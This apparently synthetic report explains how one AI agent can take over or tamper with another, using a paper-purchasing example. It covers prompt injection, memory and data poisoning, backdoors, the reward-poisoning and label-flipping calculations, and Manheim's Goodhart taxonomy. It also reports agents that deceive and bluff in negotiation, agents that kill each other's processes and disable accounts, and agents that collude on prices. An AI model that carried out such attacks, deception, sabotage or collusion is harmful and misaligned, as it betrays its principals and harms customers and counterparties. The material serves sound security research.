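# Goal co-option and direct hacking of one AI system by another

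## What an AI agent's goal is and where it can be changed

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, usually by calling tools (software functions such as search, email or payment) or by acting in some environment. Its principal is the person or organisation entitled to set that goal. Goal co-option happens when another agent causes it to pursue a goal its principal did not set. Direct hacking means altering the agent's components, or the computer it runs on, without authorisation, whether or not its goal changes. In 2018 the researcher David Manheim combined the two phrases to name a single failure, which he defined differently from the working definitions here. The attacker is the agent that takes over another agent, the victim.

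Agents with different owners already bargain with each other. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which presents a benchmark for negotiating agents, describes autonomous negotiation systems as already deployed at scale. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had copies of its model Claude trade 69 employees' belongings for a week. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human stepped in after trading began.

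### A purchasing agent and a supplier's agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy office paper and will pay at most $50 a carton. The supplier also uses an agent, and cannot sell below its cost of $30. Neither side knows the other's limit. Every dollar above $30 is profit for the supplier, so its agent's task is to get the purchasing agent to overpay. It might do this by haggling or by tampering with the purchasing agent.

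The goal is what the company wants, in this case paper that runs through its printers, arrives before the stock is gone and costs little. Nobody can measure all of that at the moment of sale, so the agent's builder picks a metric, a measurable stand-in that the agent optimises. Here the metric is how far the price falls below $50.

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system tries actions and the training strengthens those that score well. The score is the reward, and a reward function computes it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer much like the purchasing agent. For a completed deal they used

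R = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

With the paper company's figures, a carton scores 1 at $30, 0.75 at $35 and 0 at $50. Walking away also scores 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1. The formula has no term for quality, so paper that jams the printers would score higher at $31 (0.95) than good paper at $38 (0.6).

Learned behaviour is what a system does after training, and it is hard to predict from the reward function. Liu and colleagues kept their reward formula fixed for sixty rounds of training, but the buyer's behaviour changed several times. The untrained model tended to open close to its budget. After about a dozen rounds, it was bidding so low that sellers refused to deal. It then raised its opening bids, and later lowered them again while negotiating prices down over longer conversations. On products that were not in its training,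 its average reward was 0.77, against 0.01 for the untrained model. For one item with a $56 budget, the untrained model offered $50 and jumped to $56 as soon as the seller asked for $60, because it treated its maximum as a target in its reasoning. The trained model opened at $10 and closed the deal at $30.

Alex Turner went further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward shapes a network during training and that the trained agent will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake. Critics answered that a system that understood its situation well enough would score higher by choosing actions for the reward they bring, so training could favour that disposition. Under either view, corrupting the reward has no effect on the purchasing agent once it has stopped learning.

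The last place an agent's goal can be changed is in its run-time instructions, the text that tells it what to do in the current task. In Project Deal, Anthropic interviewed each employee and turned the answers into standing instructions, which determined what the agents bargained for. Their skill at bargaining came mostly from the model. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on what buyers paid or on whether goods sold. But the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more per item as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

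### Where a language-model agent keeps its goal

A reinforcement learner has an explicit reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes this function as typically a computer program on a nearby machine, with sensors that feed it and sometimes a way for the user to update it. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the user has in mind, from the observed reward, the number the learner receives. The reward channel is everything between what happens in the world and that number: sensors, labels (the judgements that people or programs attach to examples), the reward function and the transmission of its result. The paper studies a learner that interferes with its own channel, but an outside agent with access could interfere with the same parts.

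A language-model agent in deployment usually has no reward function. The formula that Liu and colleagues used could not be computed there, because it needs the seller's cost, which a real seller keeps private. Four things together serve as the agent's goal instead. The weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training sets, hold its general habits and skills. The system prompt is the standing text that the operator puts before every conversation ("you buy paper for this company and may spend up to $50 a carton"). Memory is whatever the agent stores and rereads later, such as last quarter's prices. The current task is the order it is working on.

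Apart from the weights, all of this reaches the model as text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes language models as stateless, meaning that every call starts from scratch. The only information available to the model as it writes is in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can attend to. An operator can therefore redirect the model by changing that text and leaving the weights alone. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) counts this among the practical advantages of prompting, but it is just as convenient for an attacker.

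An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIARENA*, put the arrangement into a formula:

m = π(I, P, M, T)

Here m is the message or action the agent produces and π is the language model. I is the instruction the agent has just received, P is its role, M is its memory and T is its tools. For the purchasing agent, I might be an order for forty cartons by Friday, and T might be a catalogue search, an email account and a means of payment. Changing any of these inputs can change m without changing π.

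It is uncertain whether such a system has a goal in any deeper sense. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on navigation in small grid worlds. The model coped with irrelevant changes to its surroundings, and its internal states encoded roughly where it and its target were, which is some evidence of goal-directedness. But objects that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task biased its path. An attacker would look for this kind of weakness, although the result comes from one model in a toy setting.

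The text in the context window also comes from parties with very different rights to instruct the model. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. An agent that negotiates for somebody else is a non-principal agent. The model may be courteous to it but need not obey it, and should treat instructions inside documents, search results or tool outputs as information. By that standard, the purchasing agent can listen to the supplier's agent but does not have to follow its instructions.

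Developers train models toward this standard, but the architecture does not enforce it. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent software usually joins the system prompt, retrieved documents and incoming messages into one stream of text. The model has no built-in way to verify who wrote which part.

### Places another agent can reach

The supplier's agent could get at the purchasing agent, or at what it produces, in eight places:

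- Reward and labels: while the purchasing agent is still learning, the supplier's agent could change the recorded budget from $50 to $70, and a purchase at $50 would then score 0.5 instead of 0.
- Training data: it could slip in records of negotiations where buyers accept the first price, for the next version of the purchasing agent to learn from.
- Weights: with write access to the model file, it could swap in a version that gives way to this one supplier.
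- Stored instructions and memory: it could add a note that the company has agreed to pay $48 a carton, which the purchasing agent would reread at every later order.
- Incoming messages: it could write a sentence into its quotation that reads like an order from the company's own management.
- Tool outputs: it could feed false figures to the price-comparison service that the purchasing agent consults, so that $48 looks cheap.
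- The host computer: with control of the machine, it could edit the purchasing agent's files, use its passwords or run another program in its place.
- The output path: it could leave the purchasing agent alone and change $35 to $48 in the order after the agent has sent it.

Changing an order in transit costs the company money, but the purchasing agent still pursues the company's goal, so co-option and intrusion need separate tests. False prices differ from both because they mislead the agent about the world. It may overpay while still looking for the cheapest paper.

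An attacker needs only an address to send an agent a message, but to change its weights they need control over a file that the company should guard. An and colleagues study attackers who cannot see inside the model, and consider only an agent's inputs, its role description and the messages between agents. A sentence planted in a quotation may affect one conversation, whereas a false note in memory stays until somebody finds it. Xu and colleagues cite work in which ordinary queries were enough to plant text in an agent's memory, and the text took effect when the agent later retrieved it.

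In prompt injection, one of the most common methods, an attacker places text in the data a language model reads, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. The doctored quotation is an example. If the purchasing agent then pays $48 from the company's account, it has also become a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software risks, has a broader category called "agent goal hijack", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decision path.

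How well prompt injection works depends heavily on the model. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market where agents order food or hire contractors for customers, and some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. When GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or a small Qwen3 model did the buying, injected instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no susceptibility. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics but was somewhat susceptible to the strongest injection in the restaurant market. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the differences between them are more informative than any single score.

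Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples to change what a model learns, as with the records of docile buyers. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A purchasing agent with a backdoor might bargain well with every supplier until a particular product code appeared in a quotation, and then accept any price quoted for it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by changing the weights directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In a talk, Vassilev described large-scale poisoning as feasible and warned that open models allow backdoor poisoning.

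### The attacking agent's part

The supplier's agent might send the doctored quotation on its own initiative, with no instruction beyond getting a high price. *EvoEmo* (2025) reports that manipulative and deceptive tactics emerged in seller agents with that sort of objective, and explains them as a predictable result of rewarding the payoff with little or no penalty for the method. It gives the example of a white lie about "another interested buyer". Buyer agents can also learn to bluff. The trained model in Liu and colleagues' experiment told the seller "I can go no higher" at $30, with $26 of its budget unspent. Bluffing is very different from taking over another agent, and these experiments are only indirect evidence about attacks, but they make it plausible that an agent could arrive at an attack without being asked to.

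A human attacker might instead direct the agent. The supplier's sales manager could write the injection and tell the agent to include it, or state the aim and leave the wording to the agent. In *Magentic Marketplace*, human researchers designed the manipulation tactics and put them in the business descriptions. Xu and colleagues note that agents can also run fully automated chains of attack, in which case the human may only need to choose a target.

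The agent might also relay an attack that began elsewhere. Suppose the company has a second agent that researches paper prices. It reads a web page with a planted instruction and copies the instruction into its report, and the purchasing agent obeys it because the report comes from another of the company's agents. An and colleagues call this pattern agent cascading injection. They ran 1,356 test cases on six widely used multi-agent systems, with a single malicious agent in each, and found the systems highly vulnerable. Anthropic's constitution addresses this weakness by treating whatever a subagent returns to the agent in charge as information rather than instructions, even when both are copies of Claude.

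The purchasing agent cannot tell from the text which of the three cases it is facing, since the same sentence could arrive in all of them. An investigator would need records of the sender's system prompt, its training objective, and the messages it had read before writing.

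## Manheim's definition of goal co-option

Manheim arrived at goal co-option through Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The purchasing agent's metric, which ignores quality, has this weakness. Manheim listed five ways other agents could cause or worsen such failures, and goal co-option is the last.

### From one optimiser to several

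Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguishes four ways a metric stops tracking a goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them further, using G for the goal and M for the metric.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise. Anyone who picks the highest M is partly picking for noise, so the goal turns out lower than the metric suggests. Every inexact metric has this problem. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads low because the wind is too fast for it. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a person who notices that height is correlated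 with basketball skill and takes up basketball to grow taller.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent whose goals differ from those of the party using the metric. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring professional basketball player who lies about his height. Manheim and Garrabrant call the party using the metric the regulator. They divide adversarial cases into those where the other agent acts on its own, knowing which metric the regulator will select on, and those where the regulator offers a reward and the agent games it. They call the second kind a cobra effect, after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

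Manheim was soon dissatisfied with this. In a 2018 forum post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he called the treatment incomplete and too focused on a regulator facing an agent, and proposed five failures in its place. In the journal version of 2019 they are:

1. Accidental steering: several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and this sets off a single-agent failure. Two simple pricing bots on Amazon once drove a biology book to tens of millions of dollars.
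2. Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible, for instance by spending money to outbid each other for a resource that they could have spent on using it.
3. Adversarial optimisation, which earlier versions call adversarial misalignment: the victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system. The opponent selects the cases where that model performs badly or serves the opponent's goal.
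4. Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent puts false evidence into the victim's training data, or hides true evidence from it.
5. Goal co-option: the opponent "controls the system the Victim runs on, or relies on", which gives it the means to alter the victim's behaviour.

The first two failures can occur without a hostile agent. Manheim later wrote that nothing special happens to metrics when several agents interact. The single-agent mechanisms still cause the harm, and competition and poor coordination can make it much worse in practice.

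He traces all five failures to models that do not fully account for other agents. An agent's model has to be simpler than the world, and other agents may be modelling that agent too. He links this to work by Abram Demski and Garrabrant. Their *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems facing an agent that is part of the environment it reasons about. Such an agent is a physical system "made of parts that can be modified", and goal co-option is the failure in which another agent modifies those parts.

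### Models 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3

Manheim illustrates each failure with toy models. Those for goal co-option are one-sentence descriptions without equations. In Model 5.1, opponent O directly modifies the reward function of victim V, so that V works towards a different objective. For example, the supplier's agent might rewrite the purchasing agent's reward function so that higher prices score better. If the purchasing agent is still learning, its training will teach it to overpay. If it plans by consulting the reward function at each decision, it will overpay at once. An agent that does neither will be unaffected.

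In Model 5.2, O intercepts and modifies V's output, as with the purchasing order altered in transit. The action carried out is then no longer the one V chose. Manheim counts this as goal co-option, but under the working definition used here it is only direct hacking.

In Model 5.3, O modifies scoring rules or labels that V stores outside itself, or the data V receives. (The published sentence has data inputs provided to V's "output", which is presumably a slip.) Manheim's example is a label-flipping attack on a support vector machine, a type of classifier, where changing a limited number of training labels can severely damage performance. This is closer to sabotage than to co-option, because a classifier that makes more mistakes serves someone else's goal only if the attacker has chosen which mistakes it makes.

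Model 5.3 is also similar to input spoofing, and the two differ mainly in the access they need. A supplier that posts fake reviews of its own paper creates false events for the purchasing agent to observe, which any member of the public could do. To edit the agent's stored copy of the reviews, the supplier must first get into the company's systems, although the agent may learn the same thing in both cases.

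Manheim adds that an insecure computer running an AI system is itself a weak point, because an attacker who can edit a file doesn't need to understand how the system reasons. The effects can also be delayed. Altered labels, for example, do nothing until someone trains the next version of the model, and by then the attacker may have left.

Manheim notes that the owners may discover a direct manipulation, but an opponent with the same access can instead observe the system, which is harder to detect, and use what it learns in other attacks. The supplier's agent could copy the purchasing agent's scoring formula without changing the file, which would give it what it needs for adversarial optimisation.

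### How the definition changed

In the forum post, by contrast, an agent co-opts another when it directly modifies the victim's reward function, "or manipulates variables absent from the victim's system model". The first preprint of the paper, also from 2018, uses the same two conditions. The 2019 version replaces both with the condition that the opponent controls a system the victim runs on or relies on.

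| What the opponent does | 2018 wording | 2019 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the victim's reward function | Included | Included, through control of the system that holds it |
| Changes something the victim's model leaves out | Included | Excluded, unless the opponent controls a system the victim relies on |
| Exploits a quirk in the victim's metric | Included | Excluded, and moved to adversarial optimisation |
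| Alters the victim's output in transit | Not mentioned | Included (Model 5.2) |
| Alters stored labels or incoming data | Not mentioned | Included (Model 5.3) |

The phrase about absent variables made the 2018 definition very broad. Manheim says every model leaves things out, so almost any successful exploitation works through something the victim failed to represent. The phrase also nearly repeats his definition of adversarial misalignment, in which the victim has an incomplete model of the opponent's influence. A test based on control is easier to apply, because an investigator can find out who had write access to a server but would struggle to list everything a neural network does not represent.

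Manheim moved the example in the third row of the table from goal co-option to adversarial optimisation. In the 2018 forum post, it is the second example of goal co-option, in which an attacker discovers "exploitable quirks in the goal function" and uses them to make the victim optimise for a new goal. The 2019 paper includes almost the same sentence as Model 3.2, under adversarial optimisation. Manheim also reversed part of the accompanying comment. In 2018 he wrote that exploitable reward functions become more likely as the agent and the system it manipulates grow more complex. In 2019 he wrote that they become more likely when the system is more complex and the agent is simpler, and added that agents with more accurate models of their opponents will manipulate simple agents.

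The 2019 wording is also broad in that it does not require the victim's goal to change. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model, initially unaware of each other, had to rewrite one program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. They killed each other's processes and disabled each other's accounts. This satisfies Manheim's definition, because the agents that did it used their control of a system the others relied on to stop them from acting. But a locked-out agent still had its original assignment, even though it could no longer carry it out.

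Manheim was also inconsistent about whether the fifth heading contains one failure or two. The paper's abstract names "goal co-option or direct hacking" as one mode. In *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, a forum post he wrote soon after the first preprint, he lists goal co-option with the adversarial failures and calls direct hacking "the last category". The post is closer to this report's working definitions, which also separate the two.

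### Model 3.2, where nothing in the victim changes

Model 3.2 adapts an example that Manheim and Garrabrant had named after Campbell's law, the principle that people corrupt a social indicator once decisions depend on it. The regulator becomes the victim V and the other agent becomes the opponent O:

M_V = G_V + X

M_O = G_O · X

V's metric is V's goal plus X, where X is something V's principal does not care about. O sees this metric and then chooses its own, which is O's goal multiplied by X.

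Suppose the purchasing agent gives quotations extra credit (X) for a large advertised discount, which means little because the supplier sets the list price. The supplier's agent favours quotations where M_O is high, so large discounts come with large profits (G_O). M_O is also high when profit and X are both below average, because it multiplies their differences from the average, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. But the purchasing agent passes over quotations with small discounts, so the supplier rarely has to honour these low-profit ones.

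The effect is easy to calculate if G_V, G_O and X are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Over all possible states, the covariance of G_O and M_O is

E[G_O² · X] = E[G_O²] · E[X] = 1 · 0 = 0

so their correlation is 0. M_O is useless as a guide to O's goal.

Now let V keep only the top 10% of states by M_V. Its selection depends on G_V and X, so G_O is still independent of X and still has mean 0 and variance 1. Among the selected states, the covariance of G_O and M_O is therefore the average of X, and the variance of M_O is the average of X². This gives

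correlation = E[X | selected] / √E[X² | selected]

M_V has variance 2, so Z = M_V/√2 is a standard normal variable and V selects the states where Z exceeds 1.28. In that tail the average of Z is 1.755 and the average of Z² is 3.249. For a given Z, X has mean Z/√2 and variance 1/2. Hence

E[X | selected] = 1.755/√2 = 1.241

E[X² | selected] = 3.249/2 + 1/2 = 2.125

correlation = 1.241/√2.125 ≈ 0.85

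The correlation is 0.56 if V keeps the top half of states and 0.93 if it keeps the top 1%, so M_O serves O better as V optimises its own metric harder.

The correlation over all states is zero only if X has mean 0. Manheim and Garrabrant give X a general mean μ and variance σ² but still say the correlation is zero, and Manheim's paper repeats this error. With G_O as before, the correlation is μ/√(μ² + σ²), or 0.71 when μ and σ are both 1. The error does not undermine the mechanism, because V's top-10% selection still raises the correlation in that case, to 0.95.

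Suppose O can discard half the states before V chooses, and keeps those where M_O is positive. G_O still averages 0 in the remaining states, because those where G_O and X are both negative balance those where both are positive. V then selects the top 10% by M_V. X is positive in 95% of V's selections, so G_O is positive in those states too, and G_O averages 0.72 across the selections. Manheim calls O's choice of metric "purely parasitic" because it achieves nothing for O until V acts on V's own metric.

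V loses nothing in this mild version. The average of G_V among its selections is 1.24 with or without O's filtering, so a principal who checked only whether V was performing as well as before would find no problem. If O filters more strictly, it favours states where X is far from zero. X then accounts for more of M_V, and V gets less of what its principal wanted.

Manheim concludes that methods that optimise less, such as quantilizers, are not effective against exploitative agents. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the best one. V is a quantilizer in the calculation above, since it chooses at random from the top 10%. Keeping M_V secret might work better, because O chooses M_O only after seeing M_V. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the metric secret from opponents of ordinary ability, but doubts that this would work against a superintelligent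 one.

The 2019 definition excludes this case because V's formula, data, outputs and host are unchanged. V also still optimises the metric its builder gave it. Manheim nevertheless describes the attack as making the victim "optimize for a new goal". This seems too strong, because O's goal is advanced only as a by-product of V's choices.

### Whether the list is complete

The 2019 paper calls the list "conceptually complete". In the earlier forum post, Manheim said he intended the list to be exhaustive and free of overlaps but was not sure it was either. The modes do overlap. A commenter on his later post suggested that input spoofing and goal co-option are special cases of adversarial misalignment, which is hard to dispute because a victim whose reward function an opponent can rewrite usually has an incomplete model of that opponent's influence. The modes are still useful for describing what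 the opponent needs, whether that is knowledge of the metric, a way to plant evidence or control of a machine.

The claim of completeness is more doubtful, partly because the paper excludes some failures. Its examples mostly involve two parties, which Manheim says leaves out strategies where agents manipulate others indirectly or a coordinated group manipulates the system. He allows that larger groups may produce more specific kinds of failure. He also leaves out failures that do not directly involve over-optimising a metric, such as bias a system picks up from its training data. The claim could still hold if every larger case broke down into the two-party failures already on the list.

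Indirect manipulation is harder to classify. In the example of the planted web page, the company's research agent copies the page into its report, and the purchasing agent then obeys it. The research agent has the same principal as the purchasing agent and is not its opponent in Manheim's sense. The opponent that planted the page never deals with the purchasing agent and controls none of the company's computers.

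Manheim's five modes are also hard to apply to coordinated groups. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, each with the same costs and the aim of maximising its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by using a public board of listings. Each agent was doing well by its own metric. Customers would bear the harm, but they are not agents in the game, so there is no victim of the kind the five modes require. Manheim does mention collusion, but only as something that incentives between agents can produce and that his other failures can disrupt.

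Another of Anthropic's experiments falls just outside Manheim's definition of input spoofing, which refers to false evidence in the victim's training data. A listening agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate increased, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. The listener read the false reports at run time rather than in training, so the definition would need a small extension to cover this case.

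Agents that take instructions in natural language need a larger set of categories than Manheim's. The doctored quotation orders the purchasing agent to pay $48, and an order is neither true nor false, so it doesn't fit well under spoofed evidence. A deployed language-model agent usually has no reward function for the supplier's agent to rewrite or game. Adversarial optimisation comes closest, because the attack exploits the victim's poor model of what a message can do, but Manheim's equations for that mode all involve a metric. Goal co-option requires control of a system the victim relies on, and the supplier's agent controls only the text it sends. Counting a quotation as such a system would mean that everyone who writes to the purchasing agent controls it to some degree. Otherwise, the definition leaves out prompt injection that arrives in an ordinary message, even when the victim ends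 up working for the attacker.

Manheim discussed a similar problem in *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*. He wrote that one agent cannot easily hack the software another runs on if the two interact only through a defined channel, as poker players do when they exchange bets. He added that it happens anyway, because developers keep building Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation, into their communication interfaces. The remedy he named is language-theoretic security, which means defining exactly which inputs are valid and rejecting everything else. A purchasing agent could apply it by accepting quotations only as a product code, a quantity and a price, but it could not then read an ordinary letter from a supplier.

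## Corrupting rewards and labels

A learner cannot distinguish a true reward from a false one by its value alone, so an attacker that can write to the reward channel can train the victim for its own purposes. Researchers call this reward poisoning. Manheim listed this kind of attack as Model 5.1, and other researchers have worked out how much the rewards must change for the attack to succeed and when a learner can recover from it.

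### The smallest change that works

Suppose the purchasing agent is still learning and has two ways to deal with the supplier. It can hold out and pay $30 a carton, which scores 1.0 under its reward formula, or accept an early offer and pay $38, which scores 0.6. The supplier's agent can alter the recorded scores. Its goal is to make early acceptance score 0.1 higher than holding out, so that the purchasing agent clearly prefers the early offer.

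Accepting early starts 0.4 below holding out, so the attacker has to shift the difference between the scores by 0.5. To keep its largest single change as small as possible, it splits the shift equally, taking 0.25 off the score for holding out and adding 0.25 to the score for accepting early. The purchasing agent then receives 0.75 for holding out and 0.85 for accepting early, as if the prices had been $35 and $33, and learns to accept early. Its true score falls from 1.0 to 0.6 a step, and the company pays $8 more per carton.

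Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, treat the general case as an optimisation problem. Their victim learns from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. It averages the logged rewards for each action in each state, estimates where each action leads, and computes the best policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every state. The attacker can rewrite the rewards in the log but nothing else. It chooses a target policy π† and solves

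minimise ‖r − r⁰‖

subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

Here r⁰ is the list of original rewards and r is the altered list. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the learner estimates from the altered log for taking action a in state s and then following the target policy. The margin ε ensures that no other policy ties with the target.

If the attacker measures its change by the largest alteration to any one reward, the minimum change is between ½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ. The discount γ is the weight the learner gives to the next step's reward relative to the present one. Δ is ε plus the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state. In the paper example, each purchase stands alone, so γ is 0, Δ is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and both bounds equal 0.25.

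If the attacker instead wants to minimise the total size of its changes, it should alter the scores of the rarest action in the log. Suppose the log has 1,000 purchases where the agent held out and 10 where it accepted early. Raising the average score for early acceptance by 0.5 requires changes totalling 5, while lowering the average for holding out by 0.5 requires 500. Ma and colleagues point out that attacks on a small part of the data can be easier to carry out and harder to detect.

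They proved that an attacker can teach this kind of learner any policy, as long as the log contains every action in every state. In one simulation, a learner moved around a grid, lost 1 point for each step, and could finish at a nearby exit worth 1 point or a distant one worth 2. The nearby exit was the better choice, but the attack sent the learner to the distant one. The change to the rewards, measured as the square root of the summed squares, was 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. In another simulation, a vehicle learned from 400 records to drive to the centre of a map, and the attack made it drive to a different point. By the same measure, the change was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. That is about 0.04 per record, where a typical reward was about 5.6 in magnitude.

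Some changes to the rewards don't affect behaviour. Ma and colleagues also used a world with two states, where staying put earned 1 and moving earned 0. Subtracting 1 from all four rewards in the log left the learned policy unchanged. Swapping the ones and zeros also changed each reward by 1, but it reversed the policy. An investigator who finds altered rewards has evidence of direct hacking, but must still work out whether the best policy changed before calling it goal co-option.

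### What the attacker needs to know

Ma and colleagues' attacker knows the whole log and the learner's algorithm, which is a lot to assume of a supplier's agent. Later attacks require less knowledge. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that needs no knowledge of the learner's internals and makes the good strategies in a data set look bad and the bad ones look good.

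An attacker that can watch the victim learn has a further advantage. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies a victim that learns as it acts, while the attacker adds a limited amount to each reward. If that limit is below a certain threshold, the attack is impossible. (In the paper example, shifting each score by 0.2 only produces a tie.) Above a second, higher threshold, the attack is possible. Under mild conditions, the number of steps it needs then grows polynomially with the number of states if the attacker adjusts to the victim's progress, and exponentially if it doesn't.

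Some adaptive attacks have no target policy, so they sabotage the learner rather than co-opt it. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling surfaces that redirect radio signals, models an attacker that reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the learner is doing well. The learner comes to treat useful actions as harmful.

The attacker may not need access to the reward channel. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an attack that works through the policy of another agent in the victim's environment. While the purchasing agent is learning, the supplier's agent could similarly give real discounts to buyers who accept early, and raise its prices afterwards. Every recorded reward would be accurate at the time, so an audit of the reward channel would find nothing wrong.

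### Flipping labels

An attacker can do the same to a classifier by changing the labels it learns from. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, studied which labels an attacker should flip to do the most damage when the number of flips is limited. (Manheim cites this study under Model 5.3.) Trying every combination is impractical because there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. The researchers stopped their exhaustive search after a month.

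Their algorithm looks for label flips that fit the original classifier badly but fit a classifier trained on the altered data well. It alternates between retraining the classifier with the current flips and choosing better flips for that classifier, and usually settles within ten rounds. In one artificial data set with 100 training examples, 20 flips chosen this way raised the error rate from 1.8% to 21.8%, while 20 random flips raised it only to 1.9%. On many of the ten real data sets, flipping 10% of the labels reduced one common type of support vector machine to the accuracy of random guessing.

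Xiao and colleagues' attack also did great harm to a version of the classifier designed to tolerate random labelling errors. A company that knows its labels are 95% accurate therefore knows little about its risk unless it also knows how the errors arose.

To co-opt the classifier, a supplier would need label flips that make it pass the supplier's own overpriced quotations but judge everyone else's correctly. The original formulation allows this because it maximises the error on a test set, which the attacker could fill with its own quotations. But the practical algorithm drops the test set to make the calculation manageable, so the published error rates do not measure this kind of attack.

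Labels also determine the rewards of many language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new answers. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack called RankPoison that corrupts the reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks on training from a fixed set of comparisons. A label flip marks the worse answer as the better one and can influence the score of every similar answer later.

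### Why a learner cannot correct its own reward

A learner that knew its rewards might be corrupt could try to allow for it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show how little this achieves without further information. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by its actions and each state has a reward. They then add a corruption function C, which turns the true reward Ṙ into the observed reward R̂:

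R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The subscript means the corruption can differ from state to state. The agent sees only R̂, but its performance depends on Ṙ. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the true situation from the start.

Its no-free-lunch theorem shows that if rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the agent cannot rule out any reward function or corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward x becomes 1 − x, and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. An observed reward of 0.85 might be accurate, or the true reward might be 0.15. Because the agent can't distinguish the two worlds, it behaves the same way in both, and any gain in true reward in one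 is an equal loss in the other.

The assumption that anything is possible is extreme, but relaxing it does not solve the problem. The paper also considers worlds where only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state. Even there, an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true one can do almost as badly as possible. If corruption might occur in 100 states, its average regret can reach 0.99 out of 1. The agent prefers the state that looks best and never gets evidence that this state is corrupt.

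An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so if the state is corrupt, the agent has no other observation to check the reward against. The paper's remedy, decoupled reinforcement learning, lets the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a supervisor after returning to the laboratory. Suppose at most q states give corrupt information. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, correct observations always outnumber corrupt ones, so the agent can rely on the majority.

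For the purchasing agent, separate records of the same purchase could serve this purpose. The price might appear in the agent's log, the supplier's invoice and the company's bank statement. If at most one of these could be false, any two that agree must be right. The bank statement alone would be enough if the company could be sure nobody had altered it.

When better information is unavailable, the paper suggests using a quantilizer, which here picks at random among high-scoring states. If the agent can stay in any state, high rewards are common, and 0.1% of states are corrupt, the quantilizer's average regret is at most about 0.06. This limit rises to 0.53 if 10% of states are corrupt.

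### How many observations reveal a shift

A trusted reference also makes it possible to detect the corruption statistically. Suppose the company knows from reliable records that early acceptance should score 0.6 on average. Individual scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker has added 0.25 to each. The company wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and notices a real shift 90% of the time. For a test that looks only for an increase, the number of observations is

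n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × 1 / 0.25)² ≈ 137

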